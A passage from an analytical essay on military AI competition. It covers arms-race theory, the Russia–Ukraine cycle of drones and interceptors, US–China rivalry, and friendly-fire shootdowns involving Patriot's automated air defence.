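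Early conclusions about new defensive weapons can be wrong. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, some analysts thought that cheap guided missiles had restored the advantage of defence, since a $20,000 missile could destroy a $500,000 tank. Jervis notes that later studies cast doubt on this conclusion. The evidence on interceptor drones comes from only a few wars, in which both sides are still changing their equipment.

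Even if defence is cheaper, the effect on an arms race depends on how the attacker reacts. Jervis expects the race to settle because each side can restore its security with a smaller increase than the one that alarmed it. His reasoning holds if both sides mainly want security. Suppose, however, that A can offset each dollar of B's attack drones with 33 cents of interceptors, and B insists on getting as many drones through as before. B must then spend three dollars for every dollar A adds. In Richardson's terms, k/a is one third and l/b is three, so kl equals ab. The reactions never fade, and any lasting grievance keeps both stocks growing. The race ends only if B decides the extra drones are not worth the money, or spends the money on its own defences instead.

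### Whether others can tell defence from attack

Air defences can support an attack, though they can look harmless because they do nothing until an enemy aircraft arrives. Jervis points out that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences that covered its advancing troops. Mobile counter-drone systems could do the same for an army today, since a truck that protects a supply depot from drones can also protect an armoured column.

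Rivals can therefore judge to some extent whether a weapon is defensive by its mobility and range. Jervis cites a committee of military experts between the world wars, which held that weapons unable to move under their own power were suitable only for defending a state's territory. A fixed radar and gun beside a power station should worry a neighbour less than truck-mounted launchers near the border. A short-range interceptor also poses little threat to cities far behind the front.

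Interceptor drones are harder to distinguish from attack drones. Some models, such as the Bumblebee, can do both jobs, as can much of the software, and a satellite picture of crates or launch trucks may not show which job the drones inside will do. A rival that sees a large interceptor factory must therefore consider how quickly the factory could switch to making attack drones. Fixed counter-drone equipment around cities and bases belongs in the safest part of the table, while counter-drone drones that move with an army belong in a more dangerous part.

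### Whether safety makes a state calmer or bolder

When two rivals both have cheap defences, both can feel safer because each has less to gain from attacking first. If a surprise drone attack is likely to fail, a state that fears one can prepare to defend against it instead of striking the enemy's launch sites in advance. It also has more time to find out whether an unusual movement near the border is an exercise or the start of an invasion.

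The effect may be different when only one side has defences. Jervis warns that a state which is much harder to hurt than its neighbours has "a base from which it can exploit others". He cites Churchill's report that Germany's foreign minister said in 1936 that the countries of Central Europe would change their policies once German fortifications kept France out. The forts would make it harder for France to come to the aid of Germany's neighbours.

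Drone defences matter most in this way against a state that relies on drones to retaliate. About 68 per cent of the Iranian and Iran-linked projectiles in Jalal's count were drones, so defences that stop nearly all of them reduce the harm an attacker can expect from Iran's retaliation. Interception rates cannot show whether confidence in those defences affected the American and Israeli decision to attack. Counter-drone systems make much less difference between nuclear powers, because an interceptor built for Shahed drones cannot stop a ballistic missile. Rendall and colleagues describe a fear that much more advanced AI might one day build a missile defence without gaps or find hidden submarines, though they note that some experts expect countermeasures to defeat such efforts.

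Buying defences also does little to prove good intentions. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that when defence has the advantage, peaceful and aggressive states alike will buy defensive weapons, so a rival learns little from the purchase. To reassure others, a state would have to make a larger concession, such as keeping its attack drones far from the border. Interceptors may still make war less likely by causing attacks to fail.

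### Scharre's objection to the term "arms race"

Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that competition in military AI is not an arms race in the strict sense. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which two or more rivals of similar strength increase military spending abnormally fast because of pressure from each other. Wallace considered annual growth after inflation of 4 to 5 per cent normal, and growth above 10 per cent a sign of an arms race. One estimate put American military spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. Scharre also says AI is more like electricity than a missile, because it has uses throughout an economy. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share of the budget at about 1 per cent and described an "adoption competition"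 among militaries to make good use of the technology.

These figures support Scharre's view of that period, but American plans have since grown. The Pentagon's request for 2027 would raise the defence budget by nearly 80 per cent. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would get 3.6 per cent of the total, though not all of that is for AI. Congress has not approved this money. Even if it does, Wallace's definition also requires similar growth in a rival state's military spending and evidence that the two states are reacting to each other.

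Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes the competition better than "arms race", but he still worries about where it will lead. He expects that states may automate more and more of their operations to keep up with each other's speed, and may cut short the testing of new weapons. His example of cut testing is the V-22 Osprey aircraft. Its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. But the V-22's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so the case shows that armed forces can take such shortcuts without any race, though competition would add to the pressure.

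The six-step argument can still hold despite Scharre's objection, because it does not depend on how fast budgets grow. Two states could each hand more decisions to software without spending much, and both could become less safe. But his objection is a reason against using the history of naval or nuclear races to predict how this competition will develop.

### Who benefits from talk of a race

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that the idea of an AI race persists partly because it is useful to companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. Abiri is writing mainly about civilian regulation, but the same language appears in military policy. Lawfare quotes Hegseth saying that "speed wins" in military AI, and reports that Senator Ted Cruz used competition with China as a reason not to burden AI developers with rules.

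Figures that support such claims are easy to find. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* observes that many measures could show who is ahead, including research spending and the number of military systems that use AI, but that there is little agreement on which ones matter. Choosing carefully among them can make either country appear to be winning.

A company's interest in a claim does not make the claim false. The stronger criticism is that talk of a race can help to cause one. In the stag hunt with r at 1.5, a state should hold back if it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival will. If speeches about an unavoidable race lower that estimate to 40 per cent, it should adopt the weapons, even though neither the technology nor the rival's intentions have changed. This is one reason Scharre advises governments not to claim that they are in an AI arms race.

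Abiri also challenges the value of being ahead. The gap in performance between American and Chinese AI models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, which suggests that a lead gained by cutting safety rules would not last. That figure is for AI models in general, and a military lead might last longer because militaries also have to train and equip crews. But if military leads do fade quickly, adopting alone is worth less than the 7 points in the first table, and the prisoner's dilemma may become a stag hunt.

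### Whether unreliable weapons give an advantage

Armed forces have good reasons to want weapons they can trust, and an AI weapon that fails often may seem to pose no threat to a rival. Scharre cites a 2017 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, which described the neural networks of the time as immature in reliability and hard to verify. If reliability were all that mattered, competition would reward caution, because the state that tested its weapons properly would end up with the better force.

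The objection is weak when the main danger is a miss. A cheap interceptor that misses four times out of five can still break even against a Shahed on cost, so a state can gain from a weapon that usually fails. But the objection is strong when the software might misidentify a target, because one destroyed airliner could outweigh the savings from thousands of cheap interceptions.

Armed forces also accept risks that most civilian organisations would not. Accidents caused more than 5,000 American military deaths between 2006 and 2020, nearly 32 per cent of the total, and most happened in the United States. Commanders do not know a new technology's accident rate in advance. If the true value of r is 2.5 but a government believes it is 0.5, it will adopt a weapon that makes it less safe whatever its rival does. A state can therefore enter a race by mistake, even when no real advantage forces it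 to.

### The case from deterrence

Those who favour rapid adoption mostly reject the claim that everyone ends up less safe. They argue that a strong force deters rivals from starting a war, so falling behind is the greater danger. In 2020 Will Roper, then head of acquisition for the US Air Force, wrote that "the only thing worse than fearing AI itself is fearing not having it". Vice President JD Vance has warned that if the United States paused AI development over safety, it could end up subject to Chinese AI. OpenAI's leaders made a milder version of this case to the employees who questioned the Anduril partnership.

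The political scientist Charles Glaser, whose work Scharre discusses, gives this view a firmer basis. He argues that a state can sometimes be right to arm even if it knows its rival will respond, because making the rival less secure may deter an attack or preserve a favourable balance of power. The first table leaves this out because it assumes that both sides would be content if neither had AI weapons. If B means to attack a weaker neighbour, A's restraint may give B the opportunity. Jervis, who did much to explain how fear produces needless arms races, also thought Britain had made the opposite mistake in the 1930s by treating Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances.

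American officials had a similar disagreement about the hydrogen bomb. Its supporters warned that if the Soviet Union built one first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States had enough of a lead to survive being second. Both sides wanted to deter a Soviet attack, but they disagreed about how dangerous a temporary disadvantage would be. With AI weapons, the danger could vary from one weapon to another. A base that faces nightly drone attacks cannot wait long for better defences, while a large power with nuclear weapons and thousands of aircraft can probably survive a rival's short lead in autonomous drones.

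Deterrence is also a weaker argument for adopting AI weapons quickly than for having strong ones. A weapon deters a rival only if the rival believes it works, and visible, realistic tests would support that belief better than a quick purchase. A weapon that might fire by mistake could even provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Software is a further problem for deterrence because a rival cannot see it. Rendall and colleagues warn that, because AI is so hard to measure, two states could go to war with each believing it had a good chance of winning. A government can reduce this danger by demonstrating what its weapons can do, but this would also help its rival find ways around them.

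Counter-drone systems fit the deterrence case better than most AI weapons. They can discourage an attack by making it likely to fail, without threatening the other side's cities, and a rival can observe a high interception rate for itself. The case is much weaker for attack drones that choose their own targets, because a rival may see them as preparation for a first strike and act before the drones are ready.

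## Whether rivals are in fact racing

If military advantage forces states to adopt AI weapons, outsiders should see evidence of it in what those states buy, test and say. Russia and Ukraine show many of these signs. Each has repeatedly changed its drones in response to the other, usually within about a year, though more often with new cables and engines than with AI. American and Chinese officials talk freely of competition, but there is little public evidence that either country buys weapons in response to what the other buys.

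### Four tests

If two states are racing, we would expect each one's purchases to follow the other's moves and respond to them specifically. We would also expect officials to cite the rival when they explain what they want to buy, armed forces to cut testing to keep pace, and autonomy to spread from the weapons that first used it to other types.

All of these signs can have other causes. Armies copy useful weapons from wars they are not fighting in, and officials seeking funding have reason to cite a rival whatever their real motive. War also complicates the tests, because a country under attack would improve its defences even if it had no interest in keeping up with anyone. Ukraine therefore shows how wartime pressure affects weapons design, but states at peace may not feel the same pressure.

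### Russia and Ukraine, move by move

Most drones in this war depend on a radio link to a pilot, which jamming can break. Dasdan cites an estimate that about nine in ten strikes by exploding drones fail because of jamming or because the target is out of range. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), both sides have worked on machine vision since at least mid-2023. It lets a drone store the image of a target and follow it after losing the pilot's signal. Russia introduced it on the Lancet-3 attack drone in 2023. Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, promised an equivalent in February 2024, and Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with machine vision a month later.

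The early versions performed poorly. In a video published in January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle but turned aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer still called the technology "raw" and said that the cameras on first-person-view drones could not recognise a target 500 metres away.

Meanwhile, Russia found a simpler answer to jamming in drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. The Association of Old Crows, a professional body for electronic warfare, dates their first use to spring 2024. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) describes their first use at scale that August in Russia's Kursk region, where invading Ukrainian troops depended on a single supply road. Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles than Russia in Kursk and withdrew in March 2025. By the middle of that year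 Ukraine was copying the idea, and within months it had approved more than 80 designs. Russia still made more of the drones, doubling its output to over 50,000 a month in September, according to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor.

Guidance software improved too. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, although the drone may only land near its aim point. According to the website Trench Art, Ukraine's short-range drones began using AI targeting on a large scale in 2025.

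Ukraine built interceptor drones to deal with a different problem, the growth of Russian air raids. In 2022 Russia typically launched about 100 drones and missiles once a month. By 2025 it was launching nearly 370 every eight days, or about 14 times as many a month. Ukrainian firms had worked on interceptors for several years but built them in large numbers only in 2025, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor.

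Russia then turned to faster drones. Iran had unveiled a jet-powered Shahed in 2023, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026). Documents that hackers leaked in 2024 showed Russian interest, but the drone cost $1.4 million, about 40 times as much as an ordinary Shahed. Russia later built its own versions. Wreckage of the Geran-3 first appeared in Ukraine in June 2025. The Geran-3 flies at up to 370 km/h, the Geran-4 at 500 and the Geran-5 at 600. Ukrainian air defences recorded about 180 jet-powered drones in all of 2025 and more than 2,500 in August 2026 alone, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*.

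Ordinary interceptors can still catch some of the jets, which slow down on long flights to save fuel. Euromaidan Press' *Russia turns to 500-km/h Geran-4 jet drones to outrun Kyiv's cheap interceptors* reports that an ordinary interceptor first brought down a Geran-4 in early May 2026. Ukraine's first jet-powered interceptor, the Alexa Spatium, entered service on 21 August. Russia has also begun launching a faster Geran-5 that reportedly navigates by comparing camera images with the terrain, which would protect it from jamming of satellite navigation. Ukrainian officials had not confirmed this when Zoria (2026) described it in September in *Russia is launching a faster Geran-5 at Ukraine*.

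| Date | Move | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| By mid-2023 | Russia jams Ukrainian drones | None needed |
| 2023 | Russia fits automatic lock-on to the Lancet-3 | Central |
| March 2024 | Ukraine demonstrates drones that lock on | Central |
| August 2024 | Russia uses fibre-optic drones at scale | None |
| Mid-2025 | Ukraine copies fibre-optic drones | None |
| 2025 | Ukraine mass-produces interceptor drones | Some have machine vision; pilots fly many |
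| 2025 to 2026 | Russia introduces jet-powered drones | None needed for the extra speed |
| August 2026 | Ukraine fields a jet-powered interceptor | Not disclosed |
| September 2026 | Russia reportedly adds navigation by terrain images | Central, if confirmed |

AI was central to at most three of these nine moves. The fibre-optic drone, perhaps the most effective answer to jamming, succeeded partly because neither army had to wait for better AI to use it.

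### Which moves answered the rival

Ukraine's military intelligence says that Russia built the Geran-4 to counter interceptor drones (DroneXL, 2026). Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) says much the same about the earlier Geran-3, but warns that its main source, Ukrainian intelligence, is engaged in information warfare.

The dates only partly fit this explanation. Russia was already preparing to produce the Geran-3 in February 2025, before Ukraine had many interceptors, so the first jet may have been meant mainly to outrun guns and other older defences. The later expansion fits better, because interceptor drones had doubled their kills of Geran-type drones in the first months of 2026, and by August Russia was making more jets than propeller models. Ukraine's success probably led Russia to turn an existing experiment into a large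 programme.

Ukraine responded to some Russian drones faster than to others. It demonstrated machine vision within months of the Lancet's appearance, but needed most of a year to copy fibre-optic drones at scale. The Alexa Spatium entered service 14 months after the first Geran-3 wreckage was found. An engineer quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* said the jets' slow arrival had given Ukrainian designers advance warning. Even so, Ukraine had too few fast interceptors when launches rose sharply in July.

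Both sides now also plan for moves the other has not yet made. In October Ukraine said it was working on ways to stop the next generation of jet drones (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia is building jet drones that fly 800 kilometers per hour*). By November the newest model was thought capable of 1,000 km/h, and a Ukrainian lawmaker argued for relying on missiles as well as interceptor drones (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h*).

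Officials on each side openly name the other as a rival. Dasdan quotes Fedorov, by then defence minister, as saying that "we must outperform Russia in every technological cycle". In March 2026 his ministry opened its battlefield data to partners who train AI models, citing technological competition with Russia. Militarnyi's *Interceptor Drones Already Shooting Down Jet-Powered Drones* describes the result as "a new arms race in speed".

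The prisoner's dilemma assumes that both sides would gain from stopping, which neither government necessarily believes. In September Vladimir Putin said that Ukraine wanted an "air ceasefire", a mutual halt to strikes on energy and transport behind the front, because it had no "antidote" to the new jets. A leader who thinks he is ahead has less reason to accept such an offer. Dasdan also notes that a limit on drones might favour one side, and presents the war as an illustration of competitive pressure, not a test of the theory.

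Cost also slows this competition. The jets cost Russia several times as much as the older drones, and total launches fell from nearly 7,500 in May to fewer than 5,000 in July. A researcher who tracks the campaign attributes the fall to the jets' expense and complexity. In Richardson's terms, the burden of Russia's own weapons held it back, but launches had risen again by October.

### Testing in combat

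The strongest case of a state cutting corners is Russia's V2U attack drone. Bondar (2026) concludes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that it is probably fully autonomous. Ukrainian specialists found that captured V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them but carried computers powerful enough to recognise targets. In spring 2025 Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day, in groups of two to six that the Institute for the Study of War calls "test configurations". Russia kept developing the weapon despite civilian casualties.

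Competition may not be the main reason a military would field an unreliable autonomous weapon. Ukraine's Arms Monitor points to well-documented cases of Russian pilots deliberately attacking civilians with ordinary drones. A military that accepts such attacks might field an unreliable weapon even if its enemy had no autonomous weapons.

Ukraine also sends new equipment to the front quickly. Last winter, eight manufacturers said their interceptors were ready for Russia's jet-powered drones, but the interceptors proved unready in combat, according to *Combat shows speed alone can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones* (Mukhina, 2026). On 14 August, Ukraine announced that its first jet-powered interceptors were in combat tests, and a week later the Alexa Spatium was in service. The tests may have begun well before the announcement, so they could have taken much longer than a week.

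Combat reveals faults that a test range might miss, so fielding a system quickly doesn't always mean testing it less. The danger is that these faults could injure or kill soldiers and civilians before they are fixed. Ukraine has kept some restrictions despite the pressure to field systems quickly. As of December 2025, it still banned interceptor drones over cities and other residential areas, and its stated policy is to keep people in control of final decisions.

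In the United States, Hegseth has treated some testing as a barrier to speed, but approvals still take months. There is no public case of the Pentagon skipping a particular test because of something China did.

### How far autonomy has spread

Automatic guidance on the final approach has spread furthest. Bondar reports that every model of Russia's Molniya attack drone now in mass production comes with basic homing software. The Molniya is made of foam and plywood, and its first version cost about $300. Versions with better optics and a satellite link cost up to $5,000, while Russia's Lancet costs about $50,000. In September 2025 Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets.

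This software does less than the term "AI" may suggest. The operator chooses a target and locks on, and the program follows a moving object that stands out from its background, but it can't tell a tank from a truck. Trench Art dates to 2026 a similar move of Ukraine's guidance software from short-range quadcopters to longer-range fixed-wing drones.

Autonomous target selection has spread much less. Dasdan cites reporting that weapons able to identify, rank and pursue several kinds of target without human action had not appeared by the end of 2025. Bondar's account of the V2U suggests otherwise. Different definitions may explain some of the disagreement, since a drone can select one kind of target without ranking several. Given the technical evidence on the V2U, some autonomous target selection has likely occurred, but it is far from common.

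Swarms are also at an early stage. Ukraine has reportedly tried groups of 8 to 25 drones in more than 100 operations, though few details are public. Russia's V2U drones have patterns on their wings so that they can recognise one another, but Ukraine's Arms Monitor describes this as an early experiment rather than true swarming.

Jamming explains much of this spread. A drone that loses its radio link needs to guide itself whether or not the enemy's drones can. The six-step argument assumes that states adopt AI because rivals may adopt it, but here each side's jammers give the other a reason to automate. Even if both sides trusted each other to give up AI guidance, they would still want it as long as the jamming continued.

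Faster attack drones also create demand for automation. Colonel Oleksandr Saienko, a former Ukrainian brigade commander, told Euromaidan Press that against a target flying at 500 to 700 km/h, a delay of several dozen seconds may make interception impossible. He expects operators to have less and less time "until automation becomes a requirement". Developers are working on interceptors that need little human input between launch and impact. The Alexa Spatium, built in response to faster attack drones, can also attack helicopters and ground targets, so it has added to Ukraine's means of attack.

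### What passed through the Iran war

The United States used a drone called LUCAS (Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System) against Iran. RUSI describes Iran's own Shahed drone as the design and conceptual basis of LUCAS, and traces the Shahed to earlier German and Israeli weapons. This shows that an armed force will copy a rival's successful idea. But the idea was a cheap long-range airframe, so LUCAS is evidence of competition in drones more than in AI.

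Russia may also have passed drone technology back to Iran. Iran supplied Shaheds to Russia after 2022, and Russia developed the design into the Geran-2. In March 2026 analysts examined debris and video from a drone in the UAE. Its serial markings pointed to the Kupol plant in the Russian city of Izhevsk, and it carried a Russian Kometa-M navigation unit, according to CSIS. If the identification is right, Iran was using a version of its own weapon that Russia had improved. One drone is not enough to establish how many Russia supplied or whether the delivery was part of a regular exchange.

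Ukraine's experience reached the Gulf as well. Before the war the United States reportedly passed up a Ukrainian offer of help with counter-drone defence. RUSI says American interest grew after the loss of an E-3 radar aircraft on 27 March, but it must have begun earlier, because on 16 March Small Wars Journal's *Burning Patriots, Borrowing Lessons* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was already drawing on Ukrainian expertise and sending Merops interceptors to the region. Ukraine also helped the Gulf states extend their defences out to sea with interceptors launched from uncrewed boats.

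The United States changed its position on Ukraine's offer after Iranian drones began hitting American bases. This looks more like a late response to a known threat than a race, since a government anxious to stay ahead in counter-drone defence would probably have accepted the offer sooner.

### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials each cite the other country. Hegseth's strategy describes military AI as a race. In its 2019 defence white paper, China accused the United States of seeking absolute military superiority and said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. These statements show rivalry, but the Pentagon justified Replicator mainly by the size of China's forces, not by a particular Chinese AI weapon.

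China is working on both drone swarms and defences against drones. At the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, it displayed the Jiu Tian, a large drone meant to release many smaller ones. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, it showed anti-drone lasers, microwave weapons and vehicles armed with guns and missiles. Outsiders can learn little from such displays about how many weapons China has bought or how well they work. The displays are also weak evidence that China was reacting to Replicator, because weapons like these usually take years to develop.

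Both countries can also learn from Ukraine without reacting to each other. Sutea mentions reports that the Chinese military, Sudanese militias and Mexican cartels are adopting fibre-optic drones. The militias and cartels are clearly not in an arms race with Russia. They are copying the drones because the drones are hard to jam, and China may be doing so for the same reason.

Budgets are only limited evidence of whether rivals are racing. China publishes an annual defence total but no separate figure for AI or drones. Its official budget rose by 7.2 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, below the 10 per cent growth after inflation that Wallace took as a sign of an arms race. Actual spending is probably higher than the official figure, but it is not necessarily growing faster. Even if Congress approves the large American increase requested for 2027, China's official figures show no comparable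 growth.

Russia has largely stayed out of the contest to build the most advanced AI models. Its national AI strategy names the United States and China as the leaders, and its developers adapt foreign open models, including Llama from the United States and Qwen from China. A state that falls behind in general AI can still compete in drones, where a simple homing program may be enough.

### Europe's plans

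European governments are responding mainly to Russia. Several countries near Ukraine recorded drone incursions in 2025, the most serious in Poland in September. In October the European Commission proposed a European Drone Defence Initiative, with a first capability due by the end of 2026 and the full system by the end of 2027.

The European Union also supports Ukrainian work on fast interceptors. One programme backed 12 technologies with grants of up to €150,000 each. The total, at most €1.8 million, is less than the price of one Patriot missile. Europe's plans followed Russian actions, which fits the race argument, but they came more than three years after Russia began launching Shaheds at Ukraine. Ukraine's Arms Monitor cites the Polish incident as a sign of how little Europe had learned in that time.

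### Learning, modernisation and salesmanship

Outside Ukraine, wartime learning explains more of the evidence than an arms race does. It explains why fibre-optic drones have spread to groups with no common rival, why the United States developed the LUCAS drone, and why it has turned to Ukrainian methods. In the war itself, learning and racing are hard to separate because each side learns mostly from what the other has just done.

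Ordinary modernisation accounts for some of the rest. Saienko calls the jets "an evolution of unmanned systems" and points out that the Soviet Union had jet-powered reconnaissance drones in the 1970s. Russia might eventually have built faster drones whatever Ukraine did. But modernisation alone doesn't explain why Russia switched most of its production to jets within a few months of Ukraine's success with interceptors.

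Companies that hope to sell the next drone innovation also have reasons to encourage talk of a race. Brull (2026), chief executive of the materials company FibreCoat, writes that every drone innovation by one side has prompted one by the other side. The sequence of events in Ukraine largely supports this.

Combat limits the influence of sales claims by showing which weapons work. The Russian company Kronshtadt began promoting AI-controlled swarms in 2021, but Bondar found no evidence that it had fielded any, and by August 2025 observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy. The Molniya drone began in volunteers' workshops and won state funding after it worked at the front. Governments have fewer chances in peacetime to discover that a product doesn't work, so lobbying may influence American, Chinese and European purchases more than it influences which weapons stay in use in Ukraine.

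### Whether smaller wars speed up great-power racing

Kempkey and colleagues ask whether smaller wars make war between great powers more likely. They count civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a weaker state as smaller wars, so Ukraine is included. One route they examine has two steps: smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, and this feeds arms racing between great powers in ways that raise the risk of war. They consider the evidence for the first step strong but the second step less secure, because its direction and size are disputed.

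As evidence for the first step, the paper cites Ukraine's Avengers software, which flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week in drone footage, and the way China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share lessons. North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian plant that makes Shahed-type drones. The paper also cites an estimate that China supplies 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones.

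Bondar's findings complicate the idea of a separate bloc. American companies accounted for more than half of the 705 AI-related components that investigators identified in Russian uncrewed systems, and Chinese companies for less than 9 per cent. China's role may still be larger than these figures suggest, because a chip from an American company may be made in China or reach Russia through a Chinese supplier.

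The first step is convincing for drones in general, but the evidence is weaker for AI. Fibre-optic cables, airframes and jet engines have clearly spread, but each can spread without AI. Kempkey and colleagues themselves note, in discussing terrorism, that groups such as drug cartels have so far gained human skill from war zones, not AI knowledge.

The paper describes three ways in which racing could lead to war. States may want to strike first if AI seems to favour the attacker, leaders may have less time to decide in a crisis, and past arms races between established rivals were associated with a higher risk of war. The United States and China are established rivals. The paper also gives reasons for doubt. Cheap drones may favour defence, the competition may not be a true arms race, and arms races do not reliably cause wars.

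The paper expresses the overall effect as a multiplication:

risk of great-power war = E × C × W

C is the chance of a crisis between great powers, and W is the chance that such a crisis becomes a war. E is the factor by which smaller wars raise or lower the risk of a great-power war, with 1 meaning no effect. If C is 20 per cent over a decade and W is 5 per cent, the risk is 1 per cent when E is 1, 1.1 per cent when E is 1.1, and 2 per cent when E is 2. The paper judges that E is probably above 1 but does not estimate its size. It calls the added risk from arms racing "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest".

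That caution is justified. Great powers clearly study smaller wars, but supporting the second step would require evidence that one power changed its plans because of what a rival had learned there. Russia and Ukraine have often reacted to each other in this way, but they were already at war. For the United States and China, the public evidence so far fits two countries learning separately from the same battlefield at least as well as it fits a race.

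## Errors and escalation when weapons act at machine speed

Automated air defence has already killed people on its own side. The best-documented cases are two shootdowns by American Patriot missiles in 2003, long before today's AI. Both times, the crew trusted a computer's report of an incoming missile that did not exist, and had little time or information to question it. Ship crews and fighter pilots have made similar mistakes, so leaving every decision to people would not end friendly fire. An error like this between rival states might also start a crisis, but the evidence for this comes mostly from theory and simulation.

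### The British Tornado, March 2003

Just before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. An American Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The battery's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, and the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen.

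The computer identified hostile missiles partly by their flight path. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, explains that the criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's flight path met the criteria as the aircraft began its descent.

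A second check, identification friend or foe (IFF), should have saved the Tornado. IFF sends a coded radio signal to an aircraft, and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The Tornado did not reply, probably because its IFF equipment had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler code, but the missile battery did not have it loaded.

The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that the weapon chose its target. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet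 when its path changed.

### The American F/A-18, April 2003

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in its automatic mode, a form of supervised autonomy, the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where misidentification is much more likely. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had studied Patriot for the US Army since the late 1970s, warned about this use of the automatic mode in 1992.

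After the loss of the Tornado, commanders told Patriot batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April, while this order was in force, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The two accounts of how this happened are Hawley's and US Central Command's summary of its investigation, which The Washington Post reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

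| | Central Command | Hawley |
|---|---|---|
| What the radars detected | The jet, which two batteries and a command centre took for a missile | Electromagnetic interference, which the system reported as a ballistic missile |
| How the launch began | The command centre ordered two missiles fired | An officer ordered launchers to "ready" as a preparation, and a battery in automatic mode fired |
| Why the jet was hit | The crews were tracking it as their target | The missile's seeker found the jet while searching for a target that did not exist |

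In Central Command's version, the two batteries' reports made everyone "increasingly confident". But similar radars running similar software can make the same mistake, so agreement between them was weaker evidence than it seemed. In Hawley's version, a safeguard caused the batteries to fire because the officer did not know, or had forgotten, which mode they were in.

Hawley's account would explain how operators mistook a plane for a fast missile, which Central Command's summary did not explain. However, he had long criticised the automatic mode, and the official summary does not confirm his version.

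### What the Patriot investigations recommended

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software. That design suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions.

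Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a rate of about one in 20,000, but Hawley counts them as two of only 11 engagements. As with the depot's false alerts, a low error rate still meant that a large share of engagements were mistakes, because friendly aircraft greatly outnumbered enemy missiles.

The board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths, and it did not reject automation. It recommended giving operators more control, improving communication between air defence systems, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft, and fixing the military's IFF, which had also performed badly in exercises before the war.

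The Air Force responded to the second shootdown by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected pilots but left little defence against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for a unit to request permission. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more of them at targets Patriot had to defend.

The Army later changed its training and added more oversight of decisions to fire. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that training was still too short, and that similar mistakes occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

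### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during an attack by Iranian drones, missiles and aircraft. All six crew members ejected safely. Kuwaiti forces were tense because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in the country the day before.

CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could mean a missile battery or a fighter on an air defence patrol. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the incident who suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 and said that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. The defence news site TWZ (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single F/A-18 had fired three missiles, one at each jet.

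The visible damage fits this explanation. Video showed one F-15E falling with its tail fins missing and its engines on fire. A former fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested heat-seeking missiles with small warheads, fired from behind. TWZ also considered this likely but did not rule out a larger missile fired from the ground.

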